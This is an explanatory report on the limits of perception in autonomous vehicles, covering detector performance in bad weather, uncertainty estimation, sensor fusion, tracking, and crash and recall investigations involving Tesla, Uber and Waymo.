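| | Car, clear day | Car, rainy night | Pedestrian, clear day | Pedestrian, rainy night |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deformable DETR | 105 | 4 | 25 | 5 |
| Grounding DINO | 93 | 30 | 22 | 14 |
| DyHead | 71 | 22 | 22 | 10 |
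| YOLOX | 73 | 24 | 14 | 6 |
| GLIP | 60 | 37 | 27 | 24 |

The ranking of the detectors changes with the conditions. Deformable DETR was the best of the five for cars on a clear day and by far the worst on a rainy night. A different detector would also have ranked first for cars at night if the measure had been average precision, because DyHead scored higher on it than GLIP but stopped detecting the car much sooner.

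Daytime rain reduced detection distance only slightly in some cases. Grounding DINO's detection distance for the car fell from 93 to 87 metres in daytime rain and to 30 on a rainy night. The experiment included no runs on a dry night, so it can't separate the effect of darkness from that of rain and darkness together. Streetlights raised the distance for the car with four of the five detectors but lowered it for the pedestrian with all five. The tests used only one car and one dummy, and the dummy wore a plastic poncho that made it easier to see, so this difference may be an accident of the set-up. Jiang and colleagues give inconsistent figures for the rainfall, 64 millimetres an hour in one place and 20 and 40 in another.

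These distances mean more beside the distance a car needs to stop. Vassilev, Hasan and colleagues (2026), in *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception*, a study from the US standards agency NIST, use

stopping distance = s·r / 3.6 + s² / (250·f)

with speed s in kilometres an hour, reaction time r in seconds and friction f between tyres and road. At 48 kilometres an hour (30 miles an hour), with a reaction time of one second, a car needs about 26 metres on dry asphalt with f = 0.75. At f = 0.6, the top of the range they give for wet or icy roads, it needs 29 metres, and at f = 0.25 it needs 51. Even the best pedestrian figure for a rainy night, GLIP's 24 metres, is too short. With Grounding DINO's 14 metres, the car would have to travel at about 30 kilometres an hour or less.

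This comparison is only a rough guide. The averages include strict thresholds, and an emergency braking system could act on weaker detections to gain distance, though this would cause more false alarms. The five detectors were not trained specifically for roads, and a vehicle may also have lidar or radar.

### A stop sign that comes and goes

Vassilev and colleagues tested whether five detectors trained on everyday photographs could recognise a stop sign in time for a car to stop. In a driving simulator, the car approached the sign at 30 miles an hour. It passed if the average confidence that the sign was present reached 0.75 before the car was within its stopping distance of 25.55 metres, and did not fall below 0.75 afterwards. The first set of tests had 972 scenes, combining five weather and light settings, each at three levels, with four levels of obstruction. The second had 1,056 scenes,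 with harsher conditions and more kinds of obstruction.

Recognition held in many scenes, but fog and a low sun impaired it more than the other weather and light settings did. Obstruction alone could also impair it. When a parked ambulance hid part of the sign on a clear day, average confidence was close to zero at the stopping distance and did not reach 0.75 until the car was less than 14 metres away. With rain and darkness added, confidence rose to 0.68 at 16.5 metres, fell to 0.55 at 13.5 metres and then recovered. A planner that had begun to brake might have stopped braking when confidence fell.

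The detectors behaved similarly in two drives with a real car and a person standing in front of the sign. At 10 miles an hour, average confidence stayed high from 28 metres to about 12, fell from 0.85 to 0.15 at about 10 metres, and then recovered. At 25 miles an hour, all five detectors missed the sign until the car was closer to it than the stopping distance of 19 metres. Because they agreed throughout that stretch, a safety check that looks for disagreement between detectors would not have caught the failure.

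Vassilev and colleagues list fog among the most damaging conditions, but Mahin and colleagues found that it did little harm. These results are compatible. Vassilev and colleagues simulated fog that could be very dense, and their test required high confidence at a fixed distance. Mahin and colleagues scored detectors on objects people had labelled in real photographs, and labellers may leave out what they can't see through fog. Two drives and a simulator without photorealistic images can't establish how often such failures happen on roads.

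### Patterns chosen to cause errors

An adversarial input is one that somebody has deliberately altered to change a network's output. The alteration can be too faint for a person to notice. A small colour photograph may consist of 150,528 numbers, and if a tiny change to each one raises a score by 0.0001, the score rises by about 15. Random noise has much less effect because the effects of its individual changes mostly cancel out.

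As *Trustworthy Machine Learning* explains, an attacker on a road may know how the network works, but he can usually change only physical objects, not the camera's pixels. For example, he can put a printed patch or paint on a sign. He can make the pattern as visible as he likes, because a person may take it for graffiti or an advertisement.

Such a pattern has to work from many distances and angles, through motion blur, and in many frames. An image that fools a network once may fail a moment later, and software that combines frames can ignore a brief error. The car may also have a map that shows the sign, though Vassilev and colleagues point out that maps do not cover temporary signs and may be out of date.

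One simulated test, which changed a stop sign's contrast, texture and colour in clear, bright conditions, supports both sides. The detectors' average confidence was 0.65 at 43 metres away, 0.15 at 31 metres and 0.40 at the stopping distance. It then rose to 0.70, fell to 0.42, and became reliably high only at about 8 metres. As the sceptics would expect, the alteration didn't hide the sign throughout the approach. But it worked over the stretch where the car had to decide to brake, and most of the detections available to combine across frames there would have been weak.

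The study tested five research detectors in a simulator that has no motion blur, even at high speed. Both of its real drives used an unaltered sign with a person in front of it. Neither the simulations nor the drives tested a commercial vehicle, whose tracking code, maps and other sensors might have corrected the error.

### Whether more data removes the problem

The obvious way to reduce all these failures is to collect more varied images, and this has often worked. Noise and blur, once unfamiliar, are now routine for networks trained on web images. Training on the LAION-C distortions nearly tripled one network's accuracy on images with stickers. A company that knows its detector is weak at night can label more nighttime images.

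More data of the same kind does less to correct shortcuts. If 95% of the cows in a thousand cow images stand on grass, the same may well be true of a billion, and detecting grass remains just as useful for lowering the average error. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* notes that even very large collections contain many such biases. A larger collection does have more exceptions to learn from, 50 million instead of 50 in this example. But in the camera-trap study, even under the most favourable assumptions, the network needed about 20 times as many training examples to do as well at new places as at familiar ones.

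Rare objects are even harder to recognize. Mahin and colleagues' training images contain 139,549 cars and 2,732 buses, or about 51 cars for every bus. Driving ten times as far would yield ten times as many of both, along with one or two examples each of new kinds of object.

Suppose there are a million kinds of thing that a car might meet, that the kth most common turns up in proportion to 1/k, and that a network needs 100 examples to recognise a kind reliably. In a collection of n labelled objects,

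examples of the kth kind ≈ n / (14.4 · k)

where 14.4 is the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/1,000,000. With a million labelled objects, only the 700 or so most common kinds reach 100 examples, and the rest make up about 51% of everything the car meets. Ten million labelled objects reduce that share to 35%, and a hundred million to 19%. Every tenfold increase in cost removes another 16 percentage points. The real curve may be steeper or flatter, but any long tail of rare objects gives a similar pattern of shrinking returns.

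To brake for a rare object, a vehicle may only need to detect that something solid is in the road. But it must also be able to distinguish a person in an unusual costume from a bin bag, because the person may walk.

Combinations of conditions add to the difficulty. If one object in 10,000 is a person lying down and one scene in 100 is a foggy night, about one object in a million is a person lying down on a foggy night, provided the two are independent. In the simulator used by Vassilev and colleagues, adding one setting with three levels would have tripled the number of scenes from 972 to 2,916. They consider it very hard in principle to cover every road condition with real data. Many companies and researchers hope synthetic images will fill the gaps, but Vassilev and colleagues warn that training on them can worsen performance on real roads.

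## Can a perception system tell when it cannot see well enough?

No collection of training images covers every road condition, so a driving system will sometimes face conditions in which it perceives poorly. It could still be safe if it recognised those conditions early enough to slow down, stop or hand control to a driver. The confidence that a detector assigns to each bounding box is the obvious warning sign to check.

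### Confidence scores

Suppose a detector draws 1,000 boxes, each with a confidence of 0.9, and 780 are correct. Its accuracy is 0.78, so it is overconfident by 0.12. Chance is unlikely to explain this gap, because a well-calibrated detector would get 900 right, give or take about 20.

Engineers can often correct such a gap after training. A common method, temperature scaling, divides the network's raw score z by a constant T before converting it into a confidence:

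confidence = 1 / (1 + exp(−z/T))

With T = 1, a confidence of 0.9 corresponds to a raw score of 2.2. Dividing that score by a T of about 1.7 lowers the confidence to 0.78, which matches the accuracy. But T depends on the images that engineers used to choose it. If only 600 of the 1,000 boxes are correct in fog, the corrected confidence is still 0.78, which is 0.18 too high.

A detector gives no confidence score to an object it misses. If the scenes in this example contain 1,300 real objects, the 780 correct boxes leave 520 undetected, whatever the value of T. A vehicle therefore also needs evidence about how well it can see the scene as a whole.

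### Comparing several networks

An ensemble is a group of networks that do the same task. Engineers usually train them from different random starting weights and treat disagreement among them as a sign of uncertainty. For example, five networks might each give a probability of 0.5 that a blurred shape is a pedestrian. For another shape, they might give 0.95, 0.95, 0.5, 0.05 and 0.05. The average is 0.5 in both cases, but a measure of disagreement separates them:

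disagreement = H(p̄) − (1/M) · Σ H(p_m)

Here p_m is the probability from network m, M is the number of networks, p̄ is their average probability, and H(p) is the uncertainty of a probability in bits, which is 1 at p = 0.5 and 0 at p = 0 or 1. For the blurred shape the result is 1 − 1 = 0, since all the networks rate the image as ambiguous. For the other shape it is 1 − 0.43 = 0.57, which suggests that the training images did not determine how to classify such a shape.

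Running five networks takes about five times the computation of running one, and comparing their outputs does not reveal an error they all make. If all five give a probability of 0.02 for a pedestrian who is there, they agree and all miss her. In one of Vassilev and colleagues' drives, five detectors all missed the stop sign, and networks that share a design and a training set would probably fail together at least as often.

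### Detecting unfamiliar images

Another approach measures how far a new image lies from the training images. The software takes the network's representation h of the image and computes its squared distance from the training average μ, adjusted for how much each feature normally varies:

d² = (h − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ)

where Σ records the variation of the features and the correlations between them. With two uncorrelated features, d² is the sum of the squared deviations, counted in standard deviations. Imagine that brightness averages 100 with a standard deviation of 20, and contrast averages 40 with a standard deviation of 5. An image with brightness 120 and contrast 20 has d² = 1² + (−4)² = 17, compared with an average of 2 for the training images. Its contrast is far too low, although its brightness is unremarkable.

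Engineers must then choose how large a distance triggers an alarm. If 5% of ordinary frames exceed the limit, a camera taking 30 frames a second produces 90 false alarms a minute. Most alarms will be false if seriously impaired views are rare. If 100 of 100,000 frames show such a view, a monitor that catches 95% of them and wrongly flags 5% of the rest gives 95 correct alarms and 4,995 false ones. Requiring several alarms in a row removes many false ones but delays the warning.

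Unfamiliarity is also an imperfect guide to danger. A carnival float may be unfamiliar but easy to see and avoid. A foggy street may look familiar to a network trained on many foggy streets, even though a pedestrian 80 metres away is invisible. The useful quantity for choosing a speed is the distance at which the system would still detect that pedestrian, which d² does not measure.

### Conformal prediction

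Conformal prediction replaces a single answer with a set of possible answers and guarantees how often the set contains the right one. To classify detected objects with 90% coverage, engineers could proceed as follows:

1. Collect 999 labelled objects that the network did not train on.
2. For each one, compute 1 minus the probability that the network gave to the correct class.
3. Sort these scores and take the 900th smallest, q.
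4. For a new object, keep every class with a probability of at least 1 − q.

If q is 0.85, the set includes every class with a probability of at least 0.15. An object with probabilities of 0.55 for "pedestrian", 0.30 for "cyclist" and less than 0.15 for each other class gets the set {pedestrian, cyclist}. A planner can then allow for both.

The guarantee is

P(correct class is in the set) ≥ 1 − α

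with α = 0.1 here. It holds however bad the network is, although a bad network produces large, unhelpful sets. The proof rests on the assumption that the new object and the 999 calibration objects are exchangeable, meaning that any order of the 1,000 was equally likely. The new object's score is then equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 1,000, so it falls among the lowest 900 with a probability of 90%.

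A change in the weather breaks this assumption, so the guarantee does not cover fog if all the calibration objects came from clear days. The guarantee also applies to all conditions combined, not to each one separately. If a tenth of the objects came from night drives, a system could cover 94% of objects by day and only 54% at night and still reach 90% overall. Engineers can calibrate day and night separately if they have enough labelled examples of each and the vehicle can detect whether it is day or night.

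A related method limits missed objects by adjusting the detector's confidence threshold. To miss at most 5% of objects on average, engineers with 999 calibration images choose a threshold at which the detector misses no more than about 4.9% on those images. This addresses the gap that calibration leaves, but it produces more false boxes. It also needs the same assumption, and lowering the threshold recovers an object only if the detector produced at least a weak box for it.

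### The investigation of Tesla's visibility warnings

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, is a driver-assistance system that drives the car under human supervision, using only cameras to see the road. Tesla introduced a "degradation detection system" in mid-2021, when it began to drop radar, to recognise when the cameras could not see well. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) is investigating whether this software fails to recognise poor visibility and warn the driver.

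NHTSA opened its investigation of Tesla's FSD in October 2024 after four crashes. In one, a Model Y with FSD engaged struck and killed a pedestrian, according to CarComplaints.com's *Feds Question Using Tesla FSD in Fog or Sun Glare*. By March 2026 the agency had identified nine crashes, one of them fatal, and upgraded the case to an engineering analysis covering about 3.2 million vehicles. Electrek (2026) describes this as the last stage before NHTSA either closes a case or pushes for a recall.

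NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), the closing summary of the investigation's first stage, reports that in the crashes reviewed the system did not recognise common conditions that impaired its view, or did not warn the driver until immediately before the crash. A warning that late leaves the driver too little time to stop. The stopping-distance formula that Vassilev and colleagues use gives a car travelling at 100 kilometres an hour on dry asphalt a stopping distance of about 81 metres if the driver reacts in one second, and 123 metres if the driver takes 2.5 seconds. At that speed, the warning would have to come about 2.9 seconds before the car reached the obstacle for the faster reaction, and 4.4 seconds before for the slower one.

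Tesla's responses revealed additional crashes in similar conditions, in which FSD again either did not recognize the problem or did not give a timely warning. NHTSA found that in each of these crashes, FSD either lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. The first may be a fault in linking detections over time, while the second is a fault at an earlier step. The summary does not give the number of each, so the public record does not show which part of the system failed.

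Tesla began work on an update to the warning system on 28 June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash of November 2023. Tesla concluded that the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if it had been installed, which does not necessarily mean it would have prevented them. The summary that opened the engineering analysis, also titled *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), extends the regulator's concern to the updated version and adds six recent incidents for study.

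A failure rate cannot be calculated from these crashes, because there is no public count of how often the system warned drivers early enough. The number of crashes is also uncertain. Tesla told NHTSA that limitations in its data and labelling prevented it from searching uniformly for crashes with FSD engaged, and the agency believes this could have led to under-reporting.

NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (July 2026) asked Tesla for the greatest distances at which FSD can detect and classify objects in clear air, fog, smoke and glare. An engineer would need these distances to set a safe speed. The agency also asked how long the system takes to recognise an obscured view and then warn the driver. It requested the numbers of correct, false and missed alarms from two versions of Tesla's visibility monitor, and the number of their training examples that show fog, glare or dust. The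 request leaves out ordinary rain and darkness, which wipers and headlights can overcome, although Mahin and colleagues' detectors lost more accuracy at night than in fog.

False alarms also seem to matter to the regulator. NHTSA asked what Tesla had changed to reduce unnecessary braking in poor visibility, and whether those changes made the system miss more real problems. It also asked why Tesla changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow in 2024 and removed its chime. A less prominent alert annoys drivers less when it is wrong, but an inattentive driver is less likely to notice it. Topka (2025), who directs NHTSA's Office of Defects Investigation, had emailed Tesla about a related concern that one of its features might encourage drowsy drivers to use FSD.

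Tesla's replies to NHTSA were due on 12 August. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) extended the deadline to 23 September for eight answers, but not for the one on detection distances. Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* treated the investigation as open in October, and no recall, closure or published reply from Tesla had appeared by early December 2026.

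### Tesla's case for cameras alone

Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions* quotes two arguments that Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, has made for dropping radar. He said that vision had become so good that "radar actually reduced SNR", the ratio of useful signal to noise. He also argued that because humans drive with eyes and biological neural networks, cameras and artificial neural networks are the way to a general solution.

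Humans drive mainly by sight, which is a good argument that light carries enough information to drive in many conditions. It does not show that a particular set of cameras and network extracts that information. Human drivers also crash in glare and fog, and careful drivers avoid crashing by noticing that they cannot see and slowing down. NHTSA's investigation concerns FSD's ability to do the same.

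NHTSA reports that Tesla also said, on an earnings call in April 2025, that "direct photon-counting" eliminates the degradation that glare causes. The name suggests that the network uses the camera sensor's raw light measurements before ordinary image processing compresses them. This could help in some cases. For example, if a sensor counts from 0 to 4,095 and processing turns every value above 3,000 white, a car at 3,400 against a sky at 3,800 would disappear from the processed image but remain in the raw counts. But if the sun drives both values to 4,095, the raw counts don't distinguish them either. In fog and dust, much of the light from the car never reaches the lens, and finer counting can recover only the faint contrast that remains.

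In July, NHTSA requested a technical description of photon counting, the test results and a list of the FSD versions that use it. Without public answers, the claim about photon counting has little independent support. The agency also requested material behind an internal Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us", which it considers relevant to the limits of a camera-only system. The document's contents are not public, so its title is weak evidence of what Tesla's engineers concluded. In the release notes for FSD version 15, reproduced in Teslarati's *Tesla Full Self-Driving v15 rollout begins* (2026), Tesla claims improved speed handling in bad weather but gives no detection distances for those conditions.

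### What lidar and radar add

Lidar sends out laser pulses and times their echoes, while radar does much the same with radio waves. An echo that returns after 200 billionths of a second comes from a surface 30 metres away. Both sensors work in the dark because they don't rely on outside light. They also measure distance directly, which can show that something solid is ahead even when a network cannot identify it. Waymo, which operates driverless taxis, uses lidar alongside its cameras, according to TAG24's *Tesla's "self-driving" systems under increased scrutiny as regulator expands probe*.

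Fog has relatively little effect on radar, whose waves are a few millimetres long and much larger than fog droplets, but it weakens lidar considerably. Jalopnik's claim that the conditions causing trouble for Tesla's cameras have little effect on radar or lidar is therefore too strong for lidar. The share of light that crosses d metres of fog without scattering is exp(−βd), where β describes the density of the fog. In fog with a visibility of about 100 metres, β is about 0.03, so 22% of the light from an object 50 metres away reaches a camera unscattered. A laser pulse has to cross the fog twice, which leaves about 5%. A sensitive receiver may still register the echo, but it also receives reflections from the fog itself.

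Radar has other weaknesses. Its angular resolution is coarse, so it may detect an object without showing clearly whether the object is in the car's lane or beside the lane. People also reflect radio waves much more weakly than cars do, while a metal sign or bridge can return a strong echo.

In *Mining Cross-Modal Perception Gaps in Autonomous Driving*, Cao, Jaber and colleagues (2026) measured how camera and lidar failures overlap. They ran one camera detector and one lidar detector separately on scenes from nuScenes, a public driving dataset, and recorded which detectors found each of 187,544 labelled objects. The table gives the results as percentages.

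| | Both | Camera only | Lidar only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All objects | 37.8 | 8.6 | 22.4 | 31.2 |
| Cars | 52.1 | 5.3 | 19.6 | 23.0 |
| Trucks | 46.5 | 2.9 | 24.2 | 26.4 |
| Pedestrians | 28.4 | 13.7 | 20.8 | 37.1 |
| Bicycles | 21.3 | 14.2 | 18.5 | 46.0 |
| Traffic cones | 30.2 | 16.8 | 14.3 | 38.7 |
| Within 10 metres | 70.9 | 10.4 | 13.5 | 5.2 |
| 10–30 metres | 46.2 | 11.3 | 22.8 | 19.7 |
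| 30–50 metres | 30.2 | 7.7 | 26.9 | 35.2 |
| Beyond 50 metres | 19.1 | 3.8 | 18.8 | 58.3 |

Using both sensors helps considerably with pedestrians. The camera detector found 42.1% of them, the lidar detector found 49.2%, and at least one of the two found 62.9%. The camera helped most with small objects, because few laser beams hit them. If 32 beams cover 40 degrees vertically, neighbouring beams are about 0.7 metres apart 30 metres away, so a traffic cone there may reflect one beam or none.

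The two sensors are far from independent safeguards, however. The camera detector missed 53.6% of all objects and the lidar detector missed 39.8%. If their misses were unrelated, both would miss 0.536 × 0.398, or about 21% of objects, but both missed 31%. Distance explains only part of the excess, because between 10 and 30 metres the same calculation predicts 13% and both missed 20%. One likely reason is that a parked van hides a pedestrian from both lidar and camera.

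A vehicle combines many frames and can ignore objects far from its path, so these percentages are not its failure rates. The percentages also depend on the choice of detectors. When Cao and colleagues tried weaker camera detectors, the camera-only share for pedestrians fell from 13.7% to as little as 6.4%, although it remained higher than the share for cars. The study counts missed objects but not false detections or badly placed boxes, and it does not separate results by weather or lighting. It therefore cannot show how many of the Tesla crashes lidar would have prevented.

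### When the sensors disagree

As Musk's remark about noise suggests, it is hard for a car to decide what to do when its sensors disagree. If radar reports an obstacle and the camera shows a clear road, the car must either brake, perhaps for an overhead bridge, or carry on, perhaps into a stopped lorry. Removing the radar avoids this conflict but leaves the car with no sign that the camera may have missed something.

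Probability theory offers a way to weigh such a conflict. If the sensors err independently, then

odds after = odds before × (r₁/r₀) × (c₁/c₀)

where r₁ and r₀ are the probabilities of a radar report with and without an obstacle, and c₁ and c₀ are the probabilities of no camera detection with and without one. Assume that an obstacle is present one time in 1,000, and that radar reports 95% of obstacles but also gives a false report 1% of the time. In clear conditions, the camera system finds 90% of obstacles and almost never invents one. A radar report without a camera detection then means a probability of about 0.9% that an obstacle is there. If glare reduces the camera system's detection rate to 20%, the same conflict means a probability of about 7%, which could justify slowing down at once.

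To resolve the conflict, even a vehicle with several sensors must therefore estimate how well its camera can see at that moment. NHTSA doubts that Tesla's warning system can do this. The calculation also assumes that the sensors' errors are independent, but camera and lidar misses overlap, so engineers would have to measure how often the sensors fail together.

Many systems leave this weighing to a fusion network, which combines camera and lidar features using learned weights that engineers cannot easily inspect. Cao and colleagues supplied such networks with an explicit map of reliability. From distance, direction and the density of laser returns, the map estimates the share of objects each sensor would find at each place around the car. In simplified form,

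camera weight = S_C^λ · exp(a_C) / (S_C^λ · exp(a_C) + S_L^λ · exp(a_L))

where S_C and S_L are the estimated reliabilities of camera and lidar, a_C and a_L are scores computed from the current features, and λ sets the influence of the map. With equal feature scores, λ = 1, S_C = 0.2 and S_L = 0.6, the camera gets a weight of 0.25.

Adding a map of reliability estimates raised the mean average precision of one fusion network from 68.5 to 69.6. The same extra training without the map gave 68.8, and a map of random values lowered the original score by 0.2, so the reliability estimates account for most of the gain. In a network that already adapted its weights more fully, the gain was 0.1, too small to distinguish from chance.

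Engineers can check such a map before a vehicle goes on the road, which is an advantage over hidden weights. But its inputs include no measure of light or visibility, so if low sun blinded the camera without changing the laser returns, the camera's estimated reliability would not change.

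## Can driving systems keep track of objects and infer what they will do?

A detector's boxes describe a single moment, even when camera and lidar agree on them. A pedestrian waiting at a kerb and one about to step off it can produce the same box. A modular driving system relies on its tracking and prediction stages to tell them apart.

### From boxes to predicted paths

A tracker keeps a list of tracks, each with an estimated position and velocity for one object. When a new frame arrives, the tracker predicts where each object should now be and matches the new detections to those positions. Suppose two people are expected at 2.0 and 3.0 metres from the kerb, and the detector finds people at 2.6 and 3.7 metres. Matching the closest pair first would assign 2.6 to the second person, a gap of 0.4 metres, and leave the first person with a gap of 1.7, for a total of 2.1. The other assignment has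 gaps of 0.6 and 0.7, for a total of 1.3. Many trackers choose the assignment with the smallest total and reject any match beyond a set distance.

The tracker then corrects each track with its new measurement. In one dimension, with estimated position y, velocity v, measurement z and time step Δt,

expected = y + v·Δt

y ← expected + α·(z − expected)

v ← v + β·(z − expected)/Δt

where α and β set how strongly a new measurement changes the estimates. A Kalman filter, the usual choice, recalculates these weights at each step from the uncertainty of the track and the measurement.

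A pedestrian might be 3.9 metres from the middle of a car's path and walking towards it at 1.3 metres a second. The car will reach her line of travel in three seconds. A tracker that estimates her velocity accurately predicts that she will walk 1.3 × 3 = 3.9 metres in that time and be directly in front of the car, so the planner brakes.

Now suppose the software discards her history and starts a new track. With one measurement it has a position but no velocity, so it sets v to zero and predicts that she will stay 3.9 metres away, and the road ahead appears clear. With ten measurements a second, α = 0.5 and β = 0.2, the next five estimates of her speed are 0.26, 0.60, 0.91, 1.14 and 1.29 metres a second. The estimate takes half a second to recover, during which a car at 50 kilometres an hour covers 7 metres.

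Repeated resets are worse. If the software starts a new track every 0.3 seconds, her estimated speed never rises above 0.60, even though the detector has found her in every frame. Even at 0.60, the predicted path leaves her about two metres from the middle of the car's path, so a car two metres wide would seem to miss her by a metre.

### Deciding how long to remember

When no detection matches a track, the object may be hidden behind something or may never have existed. *Simple Online and Realtime Tracking* (Bewley, Ge and colleagues, 2016) introduced a widely used tracker that deletes a track after a single missed frame. A successor by Wojke, Bewley and Paulus (2017) keeps unmatched tracks for 30 frames and compares people's appearance as well as their positions. Keeping tracks longer helps to preserve real people but also prolongs mistakes. On a standard set of street videos, the successor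 confused one person with another 781 times, down from 1,423, but produced 12,852 false boxes, up from 8,698.

Thirty frames is one second of ordinary video, but a pedestrian walking at 1.3 metres a second takes nearly four seconds to pass behind a five-metre van. By then she could be at the far end of the van, still behind it, or back where she started, so a single remembered position is a poor guide. A carefully designed system would keep a range of possible positions that widens with time.

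Predicting what people will do is also difficult when they are in plain view. The simplest method assumes that everyone keeps moving at their current velocity. *What the Constant Velocity Model Can Teach Us About Pedestrian Motion Prediction* (Schöller, Aravantinos and colleagues, 2020) showed that this method could outperform neural networks on common pedestrian datasets. But it cannot predict that someone standing at a kerb will start walking. Learned predictors therefore often output several possible paths with probabilities, such as 0.7 for waiting and 0.3 for crossing. Averaging these two paths would place the pedestrian slightly into the road, where she is unlikely to stop. A planner that used only the more likely path would drive on despite the 0.3 probability that she will cross.

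### The 2018 crash in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across the road where there was no crossing. The car was a Volvo with Uber's experimental driving system and an operator behind the wheel. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the system's output in its 2019 report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*.

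| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle (radar) | None |
| 5.2 | Other (lidar) | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8–2.7 | Alternating between vehicle and other | Alternating between stationary and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
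| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's path |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Into the car's lane |

The first detection came early enough for the car to stop. The car was about 110 metres away, travelling at 44 miles an hour. The formula that Vassilev and colleagues use gives a stopping distance of about 47 metres at that speed, with a one-second reaction time on dry asphalt.

Each time the classification changed, the software stopped using the object's earlier positions to predict its path. It therefore treated a newly labeled "vehicle" or "bicycle" as stationary at first, like the pedestrian in the example above. When a label lasted long enough for the software to estimate motion, it assumed that the vehicle or bicycle had a likely goal, such as continuing along its lane. It therefore predicted that Herzberg would travel beside the car instead of across its path.

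The system assigned no goals to objects labelled "other" and treated them as stationary. It also didn't assign pedestrians away from a crossing the goal of crossing the road, although it could predict their paths from their measured speed if it kept classifying them as pedestrians. It never classified Herzberg as a pedestrian. A correct and steady label would probably have helped, as would keeping her motion history regardless of label.

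The system detected an imminent collision only 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had programmed it to delay hard braking for one second, to limit reactions to false alarms, and the car hit the pedestrian at 39 miles an hour. Uber had also disabled the Volvo's own emergency braking while its system was driving. The NTSB found that the probable cause was the operator's failure to watch the road because she was looking at her phone, and listed Uber's poor safety management among the contributing factors.

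The system had the object in its sensor data and on its list of objects, but failed to infer from a series of positions that a person was crossing the road. Better edge or shape features might have made the labels more stable, but erasing the object's history after a change of label was an engineering choice outside the learned network.

### Do learned video models expect hidden objects to persist?

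Developmental psychologists test object permanence in infants by showing them impossible events, such as a toy that vanishes behind a screen, and measuring whether they look longer. Garrido, Ballas and colleagues (2025), in *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos*, gave a similar test to V-JEPA, a network that learns by predicting representations of missing parts of videos. They measured

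surprise = ‖predicted representation − actual representation‖

for pairs of videos, one possible and one impossible. V-JEPA passed a pair if its surprise was greater for the impossible video, so guessing would give 50%. It passed 98% of pairs on IntPhys, a set of simple computer-generated scenes that tests object permanence among other principles, and 62% on another benchmark, InfLevel. Nobody had programmed the network with a rule that objects persist.

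The result seems to depend heavily on the scenes. *IntPhys 2* (Bordes, Garrido and colleagues, 2025) tests permanence and three related principles in more varied and realistic scenes. Most models scored near 50%, while people were almost always right. A high score on simple videos is therefore weak evidence that a model can track objects on a busy street. The test also measures a model's surprise after an impossible event, whereas a driving system must anticipate a hidden pedestrian before she reappears.

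Training a road tracker to follow hidden objects is difficult because people who label videos usually mark only what they can see. In *Learning to Track with Object Permanence*, Tokmakov, Li and colleagues (2021) used computer-generated driving scenes, where the position of every hidden object is known. They gave the tracker a memory that carries information from frame to frame and trained it to keep reporting objects behind obstacles. It outperformed earlier trackers on real street videos. Even with perfect labels, though, no network can determine from earlier frames that a person turned around behind a van. Tokmakov and colleagues addressed this partly by training on positions calculated from the object's last visible velocity, so that the network learns to make a sensible guess.

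### An officer hidden by traffic

A driving system also has to remember what a person has told it to do. On 8 May 2026, a Waymo robotaxi reached an intersection where police officers were directing traffic by hand. An officer signalled the car to stop, and it did. Cross-traffic then briefly blocked its view of the officer. The intersection looked clear, so the car moved forward and hit a vehicle that came out from behind a large obstruction. AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* gives the fullest published account, based on the filing for recall 26E087000.

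Waymo confirmed that the car had followed an officer's directions before losing sight of the officer, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. Waymo finished updating the software on 6 November and filed the recall on 19 November. AutoSpies's interpretation is that the car "apparently forgot" the command. At least three faults could explain the car's behavior, and each would need a different repair. The tracker may have deleted the officer, other code may have let the command expire while the tracker kept the officer, or the planner may have retained both the officer and the command but given more weight to an empty intersection.

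Requiring the car to wait for a new signal would have prevented this collision, but the car might then wait indefinitely if the officer left. The crash also involved a second hidden road user, the vehicle behind the obstruction. The car may not have detected that vehicle earlier, in which case it had nothing to remember.

Waymo's cars had a similar problem with school buses. Waymo reported in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) that cars that had stopped or were stopping for a bus could drive on while its red lights were still flashing or its stop arm was out. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* reports that the school district in Austin, Texas, recorded 19 violations, including one in which a car stopped briefly and then drove on while a student was crossing.

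NHTSA opened a new inquiry into 2,895 vehicles in November 2026 because most of the incidents it had identified happened after Waymo said it had finished the software repair. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March.

### Closed freeway lanes

Traffic cones test inference in another way, because a row of them can close an empty lane. A car may detect every cone and still fail to infer that it should stay out of the lane.

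In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo described six events in Phoenix, one on 11 April and five on 19 April, in which its cars drove past ramp-closure signs into planned construction zones. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had made operational changes. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes with active construction. Because the cars share software, a fault at one site is likely to recur when the next car arrives.

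In CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*, passenger Elliot Slade described a trip through a construction zone in May. He recalled construction signs, lights and police in the distance, and said the car sped up.

Waymo restricted freeway driving again and decided on 8 June to recall 3,871 vehicles. It said the cars had entered construction zones because they gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, failed to recognise the zone, or both. The form's section for the cause is blank. The update changed how the software recognises construction zones and ranks them against other hazards, and it made cars slow down when they might be in one. Waymo also improved its handling of planned closures and made more remote assistance available, so we can't tell from the repair which fault mattered most. Freeway trips resumed on 25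 June.

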